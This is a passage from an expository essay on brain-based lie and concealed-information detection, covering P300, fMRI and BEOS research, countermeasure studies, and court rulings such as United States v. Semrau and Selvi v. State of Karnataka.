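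Criminals learn many details of their crimes incidentally, unlike mock spies, who learn theirs on purpose. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2014), in *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories Using a P300-Based Concealed-Information Test*, asked volunteers to wear a video camera for four hours of an ordinary day. The next day, they showed 12 of them words connected with what they had done. The P300 perfectly distinguished this group from 12 others who saw only unrelated words. The result suggests that the test can detect everyday memories at least one night later, though police usually test suspects after a much longer delay.

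A 2014 meta-analysis led by Ewout Meijer compared four measures used in concealed information tests. The average effect size d was 1.89 for the P300, 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. By the Φ(d/2) formula for bell curves, the best threshold would classify about 83 per cent of people correctly with the P300 and 78 per cent with skin conductance.

The P300 did better than skin conductance only when the probes were personal items, such as the subject's own name. In mock crimes, which are closer to police work, the two did about equally well. Most people have heard their own name many thousands of times, but a participant in a mock crime may have seen the stolen object only once. According to the 2012 overview, which discussed the meta-analysis before its publication, 80 per cent of the P300 studies came from J. Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory.

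All of these studies took place in laboratories. The overview found only two studies of the concealed information test in real criminal cases, both by Israeli researchers who measured skin conductance and, in one study, breathing. In one study, the test wrongly flagged 2 per cent of innocent suspects and missed 42 per cent of guilty ones. In the other, it wrongly flagged 5 per cent and missed 20 per cent. The police had asked an average of about two questions per suspect, far fewer than researchers recommend, and had run a different polygraph test just beforehand, which may have weakened the suspects' responses. Only Japan uses the concealed information test routinely.

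### Machine learning and unfamiliar people

Many recent studies use a trained classifier instead of comparing averages. Taha and colleagues reviewed 15 such studies from 2017 to 2024, which had 10 to 49 participants each and reported accuracies from 81 to 100 per cent. The study that reported 100 per cent trained its classifiers on seven people and tested them on three. A method that is right about four people in five would get all three right more than half the time. The review's summary lists the studies' devices, sample sizes and algorithms, but not how they divided participants between training and testing. The review's text and table also give different accuracies for one study, 81.9 per cent in one place and 96.7 in the other.

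The division into training and test data matters because researchers usually cut each recording into many short windows. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, a paper on medical diagnosis, explains that if windows from one person appear in both sets, a classifier may learn to recognise the person or the recording session instead of the condition. Windows also often overlap, so some test windows can be nearly identical to training windows.

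The second-highest figure in the review, 99.88 per cent, came from LieWaves, a public dataset of recordings from 27 people who wore a five-electrode headset for two sessions of about 75 seconds. They were instructed to tell the truth in one session and lie in the other. Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues (2026), in *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, class that figure as a result for people who appeared in both the training and the test data. Their own best classifier achieved 99.94 per cent under that arrangement. When they tested the same design on people it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to 54 per cent with three-second windows and 50 per cent with two-second windows, no better than guessing.

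A different classifier did best on new people, with 36 of 54 sessions correct, or 67 per cent. Even this is probably too high, because Nicolescu and colleagues chose the decision threshold using the same scores on which they then measured accuracy. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen session of one kind above a randomly chosen one of the other kind.

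The near-perfect scores did not carry over to new people, and Nicolescu and colleagues attribute them to signals specific to the person or session. This can't be the whole explanation, because they kept each session entirely in either the training or the test data. Every participant gave one truthful session and one deceptive one, so a classifier that only recognised the person would often have learned the wrong label for the test session.

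The LieWaves result has little bearing on the standard P300 test, because LieWaves tests for lying rather than concealed knowledge. The P300 test also compares a suspect's responses with her own responses to other items, so it doesn't need training data from other people. But the result does cast doubt on the high accuracies in the review wherever researchers trained and tested classifiers on the same people.

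### Brain fingerprinting

Farwell later marketed his version of the P300 test as "brain fingerprinting". The test measures whether the response to the probe is more similar to the response to the target or to the irrelevant items, using both the P300 and the negative deflection that follows it. Farwell agrees that the method detects information, not lies. In a 2012 review, he claimed that it had made no errors in laboratory and field tests and had been indeterminate in only 3 per cent of cases.

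The following year Donchin, Farwell's co-author on the 1991 paper, published a comment with Meijer, Gershon Ben-Shakhar and Bruno Verschuere arguing that the review misrepresented the technology's scientific status. Farwell and a colleague defended the review in a reply. Both sides accept that rare, meaningful items evoke a P300, but they disagree about how reliable the commercial test is. The evidence for a zero error rate comes mainly from Farwell and his collaborators.

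Other laboratories have reported errors, especially when subjects tried to beat the test. Farwell replies that those studies did not follow his standards for a proper test. He may be right in some cases, since poorly chosen probes would ruin any concealed information test. But if every study that finds errors is dismissed as improper, no result can count against the method. To test the method fairly, independent researchers would need to agree on his standards in advance, test a large number of people by them, and report every outcome.

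### BEOS

Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS) was developed in India by the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan. He claims that it can distinguish remembering an act one has performed from merely knowing about it. If so, it could distinguish a killer from a neighbour who read about the crime in the news. The suspect sits still and silently listens to recorded first-person statements, such as "I picked up the screwdriver". Software then searches the EEG for patterns that Mukundan associates with reliving an experience. Indian police have used BEOS in criminal investigations.

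Critics objected that Mukundan had not published his evidence in a form other scientists could check, and that nobody had independently replicated his results. In 2008 an expert committee in India concluded that the method was unscientific and advised against using it as evidence. The test also lacks some safeguards of the P300 procedure. The suspect has no target to respond to, so the examiner has no comparable way to check that she is listening.

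Researchers could test Mukundan's central claim, that BEOS can distinguish committing a crime from knowing about it, by comparing people who committed a mock crime with people who had read a detailed account of it. A third group could vividly imagine committing the crime, since an innocent suspect who hears "I picked up the screwdriver" may well picture herself doing it. The analysts examining the recordings would not know which group each person was in. Without results from tests like this, there is no good reason to believe the claim.

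### Familiarity and endorsement

The concealed information test could be adapted to study values, but the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose an examiner shows a woman the slogans of five political movements and one evokes a large P300. She may believe in that movement, she may have left it in disgust, or her brother may have gone to prison for it. The P300 shows that the slogan stands out to her but not whether she agrees with it.

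An item can stand out without mattering to the person being tested. If an examiner tells a suspect to press a button when she sees the word "razor", the word evokes a large P300 even if she has no feelings about razors. Conversely, if a woman cares deeply about all five causes on a list, none may stand out from the rest, and the test would not detect that she cares about them.

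## How uncooperative subjects lower accuracy

Nearly all the accuracy figures for brain-based lie and memory detection come from volunteers who kept their heads still, attended to each item, pressed the right buttons and made no effort to spoil the recording. The figures therefore measure accuracy among cooperative subjects, and a suspect with something to hide may not cooperate.

Subjects can also fail to cooperate without meaning to. Rissman and Murphy describe a decoder that used fMRI to distinguish faces people had studied from new ones, with 83 per cent accuracy when the volunteers were trying to remember which was which. In a second experiment the volunteers only had to judge whether each face was male or female, and the decoder did no better than chance because they weren't using their memories in the way it depended on.

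### A concealed birth date

*Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) was the first study to test directly whether people could deliberately defeat fMRI deception detection. The main group of 12 volunteers took a concealed information test in which the concealed item was their own date of birth. In one condition, none of the dates shown had any special meaning for them. In another, their birth date appeared among the others and they denied that it meant anything to them. In the third, they did the same while using countermeasures the researchers had taught them.

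The classifier for each participant was trained on the other participants' activity in the ventrolateral and medial prefrontal cortex. It classified everyone correctly without countermeasures, but its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, or four people out of 12, when participants used them.

The sample is too small to show that the test is perfect even with cooperative people, because a test that detected only 78 per cent of them would get all 12 right about one time in 20. But the fall from 12 detected to four when subjects were uncooperative is far too large to be due to chance.

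The volunteers secretly attached meaning to some of the neutral dates, so their birth dates no longer stood out. They still remembered their birthdays and did not have to suppress the memory. The classifier had been responding to how much one item stood out from the rest, which usually depends on what a person knows but also on what she chooses to do with the other items.

The accuracy of such a test in practice depends on how many people try to beat it. If a share q of the people with concealed knowledge use countermeasures, and the test detects a share s₀ of those who don't and s₁ of those who do, its overall sensitivity is

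(1 − q)s₀ + q·s₁

With the figures from Ganis and colleagues, sensitivity is 1 without countermeasures (s₀) and 0.33 with them (s₁), so it is 0.67 if half of the people with the knowledge use countermeasures (q = 0.5). Suppose also that the test never flags an uninformed person. A negative result then clears the suspect if nobody uses countermeasures, but it only multiplies the odds that the suspect has the knowledge by 0.33 if half of those with the knowledge use them, and by 0.67 if all do. Neither q nor the base rate of lying can be learned from brain data. This is a problem for the proposal by Kozel and colleagues that fMRI might help to rule out suspects, because a guilty person who beats the test gets the same result as an innocent one.

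### Hiding a memory from a decoder

*Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns* (Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to an eyewitness looking through photographs than to recognising a birth date in a short list. Twenty-four men studied 200 faces, each shown twice for two seconds. A day later they saw these faces in the scanner, mixed with 200 new ones. For the first half of the session they reported honestly whether they recognised each face.

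In the second half of the experiment, Uncapher and colleagues asked participants to fool a computer that was decoding their memories. Participants had to press the opposite button and also change what they were thinking about. When they recognised a face, they turned their attention away from the memory, and when a face was new, they called up memories of someone else. They still had to decide privately whether they knew each face before they could choose what to do. The researchers designed the task to resemble the behaviour of a suspect who only seems to cooperate.

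A decoder trained on some of the honest trials and tested on the others had an area under the curve of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and labelled 63 per cent of trials correctly. It was right on 73 per cent of the tenth of trials where it was most confident. A decoder trained on honest trials and tested on the concealment trials had an area under the curve of 0.51, and even its most confident answers were right only 52 per cent of the time.

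Some of the memory signal remained. The researchers got an area under the curve of 0.55 using only the readings from four to six seconds after a face appeared. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, these readings mostly reflect the moment when the volunteer was deciding whether he knew the face. The early signal was easier to decode in men with better memory for the faces. When the researchers trained a decoder on this early stage of the honest trials and tested it on readings from eight to ten seconds into the concealment trials, the area under the curve was 0.43, slightly but reliably worse than chance. By then the decoder tended to classify recognised faces as new and new faces as recognised.

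Uncapher and colleagues also trained a decoder on the concealment trials themselves. It distinguished old faces from new ones better than the honest-trial decoder did on honest trials. The men's brain activity still differed between the two kinds of face, but the difference no longer looked like ordinary recognition. This decoder may largely have learned to tell the two concealment strategies apart. To build one like it for a suspect, an examiner would need labelled examples of that suspect concealing things in the same way, which the suspect has no reason to provide. More detailed recordings would not solve this. A complete record of an emulated person's brain activity would include any attempt to hide her thoughts, but a decoder trained only on her candid moments could still misread it.

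Rissman and Murphy point out that the memories of the faces were weak and had little context, so they were probably easier to conceal than the memory of a crime. Uncapher and colleagues found some support for this. In men who remembered the faces better, activity in the left angular gyrus, a parietal region that responds during recollection, was less likely to reverse when they tried to conceal what they remembered. The hippocampus, which is also involved in recollection, showed no such relationship. However, the birth-date experiment shows that people can sometimes conceal even strong memories.

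### EEG tests designed to resist countermeasures

The standard P300 test has the same weakness as the fMRI test of birth dates. Subjects can learn to make the irrelevant items as meaningful as the probe, the crime detail that should stand out. J. Peter Rosenfeld, who helped run the birth-date study, had shown this for EEG in 2004 and then set out to build a test that would withstand this tactic.

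The result was the complex trial protocol, which Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues introduced in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)* (2008). In the standard test, a subject decides whether each word is the target while perhaps also recognising it from the crime. The two tasks compete for attention, which makes the P300 smaller. The new protocol separates them. Each trial begins with either the probe or an irrelevant item, and the subject presses the same button for either, to show that she saw it. A second or two later a string of digits appears, and only then does she decide whether it is a target. Because she has nothing else to decide when the first item appears, she should respond more strongly and more automatically to a meaningful one.

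False positive rates in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)* ranged from 0 to 8 per cent across two experiments. Subjects who used countermeasures also responded more slowly to the first item, which revealed what they were doing. Rissman and Murphy report that in several later studies by Rosenfeld's group, sensitivity and specificity stayed above 90 per cent when subjects used countermeasures. In *Mock crime application of the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP) P300-based concealed information* (2011), guilty volunteers learned the crucial detail only by committing the mock crime, and overall accuracy across the guilty, innocent and countermeasure groups was 92 per cent.

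Other results are weaker. Some subjects learned to carry out the countermeasure without slowing down, so their response times no longer revealed its use. The test still detected more than 80 per cent of these subjects. The 2013 *Review of recent studies and issues regarding the P300-based complex trial protocol* reports that accuracy in mock-crime versions had fallen from 90 to 75 per cent, and attributes its recovery to additions such as feedback during the test.

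Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory that invented the protocol. Rissman and Murphy knew of only one independent test, which largely replicated the main findings but found some vulnerability to countermeasures. In another independent test, *An independent validation of the EEG-based complex trial protocol with autobiographical data*, Funicelli, White and colleagues (2021) tested 45 students on their surnames. The protocol correctly identified all 14 innocent students, 15 of 16 guilty students who did nothing to resist, and 14 of 15 who used a mental countermeasure. This last result gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity, since a test with a true sensitivity of 75 per cent would catch at least 14 out of 15 about 8 per cent of the time. Recognition of a surname is also easier to detect than recognition of the details of a crime.

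Subjects can also try to suppress the memory itself instead of making other items stand out. Two studies found that this could reduce the P300 to remembered events. When Rosenfeld's laboratory later made the second part of the task slightly easier, subjects who tried to suppress their recognition did not differ significantly from guilty subjects who did not try. The task's difficulty may therefore have caused the earlier reduction. In another study, trying to suppress the response to very familiar information, such as one's own name, either had no effect or increased the response.

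In the feedback concealed information test, a computer tells the subject after each answer whether it has caught her lying, and researchers measure her brain's response to both the item and the verdict. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information*, had 60 volunteers steal a ring and 30 others visit the same room without stealing anything. Half of the thieves learned a countermeasure that made some irrelevant items more significant. The verdicts on the ring and the irrelevant items were random.

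As in earlier tests, the P300 to the items themselves was less accurate when subjects used countermeasures. Its area under the curve for telling thieves from innocent people fell from 0.82 to 0.69. The figure for the P300 to the verdicts was 0.80 without countermeasures and 0.86 with them, an increase well within the margin of error. Combining all the measures gave 0.87 without countermeasures but 0.79 with them, so with an uncooperative subject, an examiner who added the item response to the verdict response would do worse than one who used the verdict response alone.

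Zheng and colleagues suggest that the thieves cared more about verdicts on the ring because they were trying to conceal it, whatever they did with the other items. If so, the test measures the motive to conceal the ring as well as the memory of it. But the volunteers were taught a countermeasure for their response to the items, not for their response to the verdicts. A subject who knew that the verdicts were random might stop caring about them, and an innocent suspect who had heard that a ring was missing might care a great deal.

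### Rehearsed lies and fatigue

Practice should also make a lie harder to detect with tests that look for mental effort. *The Pitfalls of fMRI-Based Lie Detection* (2014), a Debunking Denialism blog post about a review article, mentions the possibility that rehearsing a false statement makes it more automatic and reduces the mental load. The reasoning is plausible, but the post is weak evidence that rehearsal works in a scanner. Rehearsal would also help only with questions the liar had anticipated. It should be of little use against a recognition test, because rehearsing a cover story does not stop a culprit from recognizing the murder weapon.

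Fatigue could lower accuracy even if the subject wanted to help. A tired person's responses may be noisier, and she may be worse at distinguishing what she remembers from what she doesn't. Uncapher and colleagues had to consider fatigue because the concealment trials always came after the honest ones, in a session with more than an hour of scanning. They doubted that it explained their result because a decoder trained on the first honest run worked equally well on later honest runs, and one trained on the concealment trials did very well even though those trials came last. The men also said that trying to beat the computer was more engaging than the honest task.

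These checks make fatigue an unlikely explanation for one result in young, healthy men who could rest between runs, but they don't show how a decoder would perform on a suspect who had been awake all night. Fatigue could also make it harder for a guilty person to fool the decoder, since keeping up a mental strategy for an hour takes concentration.

### The argument from countermeasures

Critics use these findings to argue that brain-based tests are unreliable where they matter most. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

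- The tests measure a signal that usually accompanies lying or recognition, and not the lie or the memory itself.
- People can change the signal deliberately while their beliefs and memories stay the same.
- The people an examiner most wants to catch have the strongest reason to do this.
- The examiner cannot tell when they have done it.

It follows that accuracy among cooperative volunteers is a poor guide to accuracy among guilty suspects.

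Few people dispute that the signal is indirect, but whether subjects can change it at will depends on the test. fMRI experiments show that people can change prefrontal responses to a birth date and patterns of face recognition, but the evidence that they can do so in the complex trial protocol is much weaker. Guilty suspects generally have a motive to change the result, but they also have to know how the test works. Innocent people who fear a false accusation may try to influence the result too.

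Defenders can reply that every test invites countermeasures, and that police still look for fingerprints even though burglars wear gloves. They can argue that what matters is how easy a countermeasure is to use and how easily an examiner can detect it. Rissman and Murphy judge that countermeasures have only a modest effect on a well-designed complex trial protocol and may be usable only by highly trained subjects. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld (2012) go further and claim that the protocol typically detects both the hidden knowledge and the attempt to hide it.

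Like gloves, countermeasures weaken negative results more than positive ones. In the earlier example of a six-question concealed information test, a positive result multiplied the odds that the subject had the concealed information by about 53. If countermeasures cut the test's sensitivity from 90 to 33 per cent and did not affect uninformed subjects' results, a positive result would still multiply the odds by about 19. A negative result would reduce the odds to only about two-thirds of their previous value, instead of a tenth.

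fMRI memory detection does badly by the defenders' own standard, though. The countermeasures needed little preparation. Uncapher and colleagues explained theirs to the men in the scanner, partway through the session. The countermeasures were also hard to detect, because the men took about as long to answer as they had when they were honest. The main change was that they no longer recognised old faces faster than they rejected new ones, and a person who really knew none of the faces wouldn't show that difference either.

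Slow responses in the complex trial protocol may show that a subject is trying to influence the test, but a frightened innocent person could do the same, so an examiner can reasonably call the result inconclusive but cannot treat it as proof of guilt. The evidence that tests resist countermeasures also covers only the strategies that researchers thought of and taught. A more demanding study would pay subjects to beat the test by any method they liked, give them time to practise with the equipment, and have examiners judge the recordings without knowing who had tried.

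## Why courts have excluded brain-based lie detection

Between 2010 and 2012, lawyers in three American cases offered fMRI scans to show that their client or witness was telling the truth. The judge in each case refused to let jurors hear about the scans. American judges decide whether an expert may testify before a jury, and a lawyer who wants to present a new scientific method has to satisfy one of two tests.

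### The rules for scientific evidence

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted an expert to testify about a "deception test" that measured blood pressure. Miller (2010) recounts the theory in *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P*: truth comes without conscious effort, while a lie takes effort and raises the blood pressure. Lie detection by fMRI relies on nearly the same idea but measures activity in the frontal lobes instead. The appeals court in Washington refused the testimony because a scientific method must first have won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". According to Maryland Appellate Blog's *The End of Frye-Reed* (2017), no other court cited the decision for a decade, and the few that cited it before the Second World War were mostly dealing with lie detectors. It later became the usual standard for scientific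 evidence across the country.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test of general acceptance in the federal courts with a broader inquiry under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which covers expert testimony. The judge considers whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether they have published it after peer review, how often it errs, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. Judges therefore have to examine the reasons for scientists' opinion of a method, whereas under Frye they mainly need to know the opinion. Most states have adopted Daubert, but a significant minority, including New York, have kept Frye.

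Rule 702 also requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 states that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Some judges had been leaving doubts about reliability for jurors to weigh. The amendment makes it harder to get a doubtful lie test admitted in federal court.

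Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude even reliable, relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead jurors, confuse the issues or cause unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### United States v. Semrau

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, was the first appeals court to rule on fMRI lie detection, in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012). Semrau was a psychologist whose two companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes and billed public health insurance for it. The psychiatrists circled a code on a log sheet for each visit. Prosecutors said Semrau had his staff bill a better-paid code instead. In July 2003, for example, the payment in Mississippi for the code the psychiatrists used fell from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, the company began billing a code there that paid $45.

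A grand jury charged Semrau with 60 counts of healthcare fraud and 12 of money laundering. To convict him of fraud, the jury had to find that he intended to defraud the insurers. Semrau said the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from an insurer's telephone helpline. His lawyer hoped a brain scan would support his claim of good faith.

The lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos and a co-author of the mock sabotage study, who agreed to test Semrau and testify for free. Semrau saw questions on a screen, such as whether he had used a code to cheat Medicare, with an instruction to lie or tell the truth. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, Cephos compared activity in three brain regions when he was told to lie and when he was told to tell the truth. Cephos would conclude that his denials of fraud were true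 if they produced less activity than the answers he gave as lies.

This method assumes that all lies produce similar brain activity. Semrau's lies were false denials if he was guilty, but if he was innocent, they were false confessions he made on instruction. Laken's own research group had warned in an earlier paper, which the magistrate judge quoted, that false confessions and false denials may produce different brain patterns.

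Laken scanned Semrau twice on 30 December 2009, for about 16 minutes each time. The scan about the billing codes classed him as "not deceptive". The other, about billing separately for a test of involuntary movements, classed him as "being deceptive". Semrau had complained of fatigue, so Laken repeated that scan two weeks later, in the evening and with shorter questions. This time the result was "not deceptive".

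### What the company claimed and conceded

At a hearing in May 2010, Laken cited studies with accuracy rates of 86 to 97 per cent. Under cross-examination, he conceded that accuracy in the mock sabotage study had dropped to 71 per cent. He also described "a huge false positive problem", in which the method classed 60 to 70 per cent of honest people as liars. In one 2009 study, it correctly identified only 6 per cent of truthful people.

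Laken used that last figure to explain away the unfavourable scan, writing in his report that a positive result in a person who claims to be truthful "is only accurate 6 percent of the time". Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called this kind of inference mathematically wrong. The 6 per cent is the test's specificity, not the chance that a positive result is right. If half the people tested are lying and the test catches them all, a positive result is right 52 per cent of the time.

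Laken also described the favourable third scan in his report as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". A pass would prove honesty only if no liar ever passed. If honest people and liars each pass 6 per cent of the time, a pass is no evidence of honesty. The mock sabotage study was far too small to rule out liars passing at that rate.

These figures also fit Semrau's own results poorly. If an honest person has a 6 per cent chance of passing each scan and the scans are independent, the chance of passing at least two out of three is

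3(0.06)²(0.94) + (0.06)³ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. Semrau's two passes would therefore be surprising even if he was honest. The 6 per cent figure probably didn't apply to him, and nobody knew what figure did.

### Why the scans failed under Rule 702

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham, who held the hearing, recommended excluding the scans. The trial judge agreed, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision in September 2012. The appeals court reviewed whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, so its ruling is not a finding that fMRI lie detection cannot work. The court also could not consider research published after the hearing.

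Pham accepted that scientists could test the theory behind the scans and had published peer-reviewed studies of it. But nobody knew how often the method was wrong outside the laboratory. Semrau's lawyers objected that Pham had invented the distinction between the laboratory and the real world. Stranch replied that Laken's own mock sabotage paper made the same distinction when it acknowledged that its volunteers did not face the jeopardy of a real suspect.

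The tests on Semrau also differed from the studies cited to support them, because he was 63 and the volunteers in those studies were between 18 and 50. Laken had assumed that age would make no difference because he saw no effect within that range, but he conceded that nobody knew how the method worked on a man of 63.

The third scan was another departure from the studies. Stranch worried that a "huge false positive problem" could justify retesting anyone until a favourable result appeared. If a scan wrongly clears a liar 20 per cent of the time, a liar who takes five independent scans has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least one. Laken's reason for the third scan was plausible, since fatigue can lower accuracy, but he applied it only to the result that hurt his client. On cross-examination he acknowledged that fatigue might have spoiled the favourable first scan too.

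### Why the scans failed under Rule 403

The Sixth Circuit held that Rule 403 would have justified excluding the scans even if they had satisfied Rule 702. The prosecution did not know about the tests beforehand, so it could not propose questions or observe. Laken testified that Cephos would never have released an unfavourable result, so Semrau risked nothing by taking the tests. When defendants can withhold failed tests, a court can't tell how many there have been.

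Laken also could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, because the scan produced one result for his answers as a whole. He conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions, and he could not say how many lies a person could tell and still pass. The jury, however, had to judge dozens of separate acts. Two counts had already been dismissed, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on the rest. Stranch noted that an overall result of "not deceptive" was consistent with guilt on a small part of the charges.

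The court was also wary of lie tests whose only purpose is to make a witness more believable. It cited a 1998 Supreme Court decision about the polygraph, *United States v. Scheffer*, which warned that an "aura of infallibility" could lead jurors to give up judging credibility for themselves.

The court left open the possibility that a better method could one day be admissible. In *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau*, Greely called the ruling correct given what was known at the time. He directed a Stanford centre that had given information to the prosecutor, but his qualification is close to the court's own.

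### Missing ground truth and present belief

Even if scientists studied older volunteers, agreed on a standard procedure and let both sides choose the questions, they would still have trouble measuring accuracy in real cases. Laken himself asked, "what is the real world baseline truth[?]" Stranch observed that only Semrau knew whether he was lying, so nobody could check with certainty whether any of the three scans was right.

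Semrau's lawyers relied on a 1993 decision in which the same court admitted DNA evidence while the technique was new. Scientists can check a DNA test by seeing whether it matches two samples from the same person, but they can't check a lie detector against a suspect's denial unless they already know whether the denial is true.

A jury's verdict is a poor substitute for knowing whether a suspect is guilty, since jurors also make mistakes. Confessions are better evidence of guilt but create a misleading sample. Suppose a test flags 60 of 100 guilty suspects. The police question those 60 harder, and 30 confess, but only two of the 40 who passed do. A researcher who studies the 32 who confessed will find that the test caught 30 of them, or 94 per cent. Its true sensitivity is 60 per cent, but most of the guilty people it missed never enter the sample.

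The problem is worse with values. A record of a call to the helpline might have supported Semrau's account of the advice he received, but no comparable record could establish what somebody cares about. Their conduct over many years would be some evidence.

Laken also conceded that a scan shows only whether someone believes what they are saying at the time of the test. The jury needed to know what Semrau had intended when he billed the insurers several years earlier. If he had meant to cheat but had since come to believe he acted in good faith, even a perfect lie detector would pass him. Laken knew of no research on the effect of a "long-term lie".

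This limitation matters less when an examiner wants to know what a person values now, because that is a present state. But a test of belief would still show only what the person believes she values.

### Wilson v. Corestaff and the role of the jury

Two weeks before Pham issued his report, a New York court excluded a Cephos scan for a different reason. Cynette Wilson, a temporary worker, said an employment agency had stopped giving her assignments because she complained about an offensive photograph sent to her workstation. Only one witness, Ronald Armstrong, could testify that an agency employee had told him not to place her. Wilson wanted Laken to testify that Armstrong was telling the truth "to a very high probability".

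In New York, experts may testify only on matters beyond the understanding of an ordinary juror. Miller held that jurors can judge whether a witness is honest, so Laken's testimony was inadmissible regardless of whether fMRI was reliable. He added that even a brief look at the scientific literature showed that the method lacked general acceptance. He also relied on a 1959 New York decision that warned that jurors faced with rival experts on credibility might lose sight of the case.

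This objection would apply even to a perfect lie detector. It depends on jurors being good at judging honesty, but people distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance. The worry about rival experts is more persuasive, because jurors who judge witnesses poorly may find it even harder to settle a dispute about how to analyse a brain scan.

### The Gary Smith murder case

Gary Smith, a former US Army Ranger, was accused of shooting his roommate, Michael McQueen, in 2006. *Debate on brain scans as lie detectors highlighted in Maryland murder trial* (Laris, 2012) reports that Smith gave detectives three different accounts and eventually said that McQueen had shot himself. A jury convicted Smith, but Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial. Before the retrial, No Lie MRI scanned his brain while he answered questions about the death.

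The technicians first had Smith lie about his military service, for instance by denying that he had served in Iraq. They then compared his brain activity during these lies with his activity when he denied killing McQueen. Frank Haist, a consultant for the company, testified that the two looked different, but acknowledged that "the MRI is not a truth machine." The scans could differ for reasons other than lying. Smith had nothing to lose when he lied about Iraq, and he may have been grieving for his friend when he answered questions about McQueen. The difference between the scans therefore can't show that his denial was true.

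Judge Eric Johnson heard three days of testimony. Both sides cited the experiment with concealed birth dates, the defence for its perfect accuracy and the prosecution for the tiny finger and toe movements that defeated the test. Johnson found the subject "absolutely fascinating" but excluded the scans. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* quotes his written ruling that the technique "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community".

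The jury acquitted Smith of second-degree murder but convicted him of involuntary manslaughter and a handgun offence, as CBS News' *Ranger Convicted Of Manslaughter In Roommate Death* reported. An appeals court overturned these convictions too. According to VICE's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials*, a judge refused in 2015 to hold another hearing on the scans. Maryland's highest court adopted Daubert in 2020, so a similar scan would now have to meet a different test there.

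### Recognition tests in Iowa and India

Courts have also considered EEG tests for concealed knowledge. In 2000, Lawrence Farwell tested Terry Harrington, who was serving a life sentence in Iowa for a 1977 murder. Farwell reported that Harrington's brain responded to details of his alibi but not to details of the crime. The lack of a response to the crime is weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty man might have forgotten the details after 23 years.

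In *Harrington v. State* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court reversed a trial court's decision to deny Harrington a new trial because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect. It did not need to rule on the brain test, so the case is not a precedent for admitting one. Kraft and Giordano (2017), in *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, note that judges typically discount brain fingerprinting because it lacks general acceptance.

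India went further than the United States in using brain tests before restricting them. In 2008, a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé and treated her BEOS result as evidence that she had taken part. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India held that compelling anyone to undergo brain tests, polygraphs or interrogation under sedative drugs violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty.

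The court regarded the results as testimony because they reveal what a person knows. It reasoned that subjects have no conscious control over their responses, so even the results of a voluntary test are inadmissible on their own. Prosecutors may still use other evidence that police discover with the help of a voluntary test. The experiments on countermeasures show that subjects have more control than the court supposed, but suspects are unlikely to know the techniques, and the objection to forcing information out of them does not depend on whether they could resist. The court applied *Selvi* again in 2025 to set aside an order allowing police to question suspects under sedation.

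American law has not settled whether a compelled brain test counts as testimony. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court allowed police to take a suspect's blood against his will because the sample was physical evidence and did not communicate anything. Kraft and Giordano point out that in the same decision the Court expressed doubt about compelled lie tests, even ones that record only involuntary bodily responses.

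### Should law and science have different standards?

Haist thought it arbitrary to exclude Smith's scans when both sides could call experts to interpret the bloodstains at the scene, because he considered the validity of bloodstain interpretation highly questionable. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed a more general version of this complaint in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010). Rakoff, a federal judge and friend of Schauer's, sets out the argument in his tribute *Fred Schauer* (2026).

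Unlike scientists, courts must reach a verdict even without a good method. If the judge excludes a scan, jurors will rely on cues such as whether a witness sweats or looks nervous, which research shows are unreliable. An imperfect test might be better than those cues. Schauer concluded that judges should admit methods that fall short of scientific standards, as long as they are not worthless, and let the other side challenge them in court.

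He also argued that the accuracy the law needs depends on how it uses the evidence. In his example, reported in University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, a scan is right 60 per cent of the time. Nobody should be convicted on such a scan alone, but in his view it could be enough to raise a reasonable doubt in a defendant's favour.

A scan would affect the verdict only when the other evidence leaves the case close to the borderline. If the test is right 60 per cent of the time for both liars and honest people, a defendant's pass multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. If the other evidence makes guilt 50 per cent likely, a pass reduces that to 40 per cent, but jurors should acquit even without the scan. If the other evidence makes guilt 95 per cent likely, a pass reduces it only to 93 per cent.

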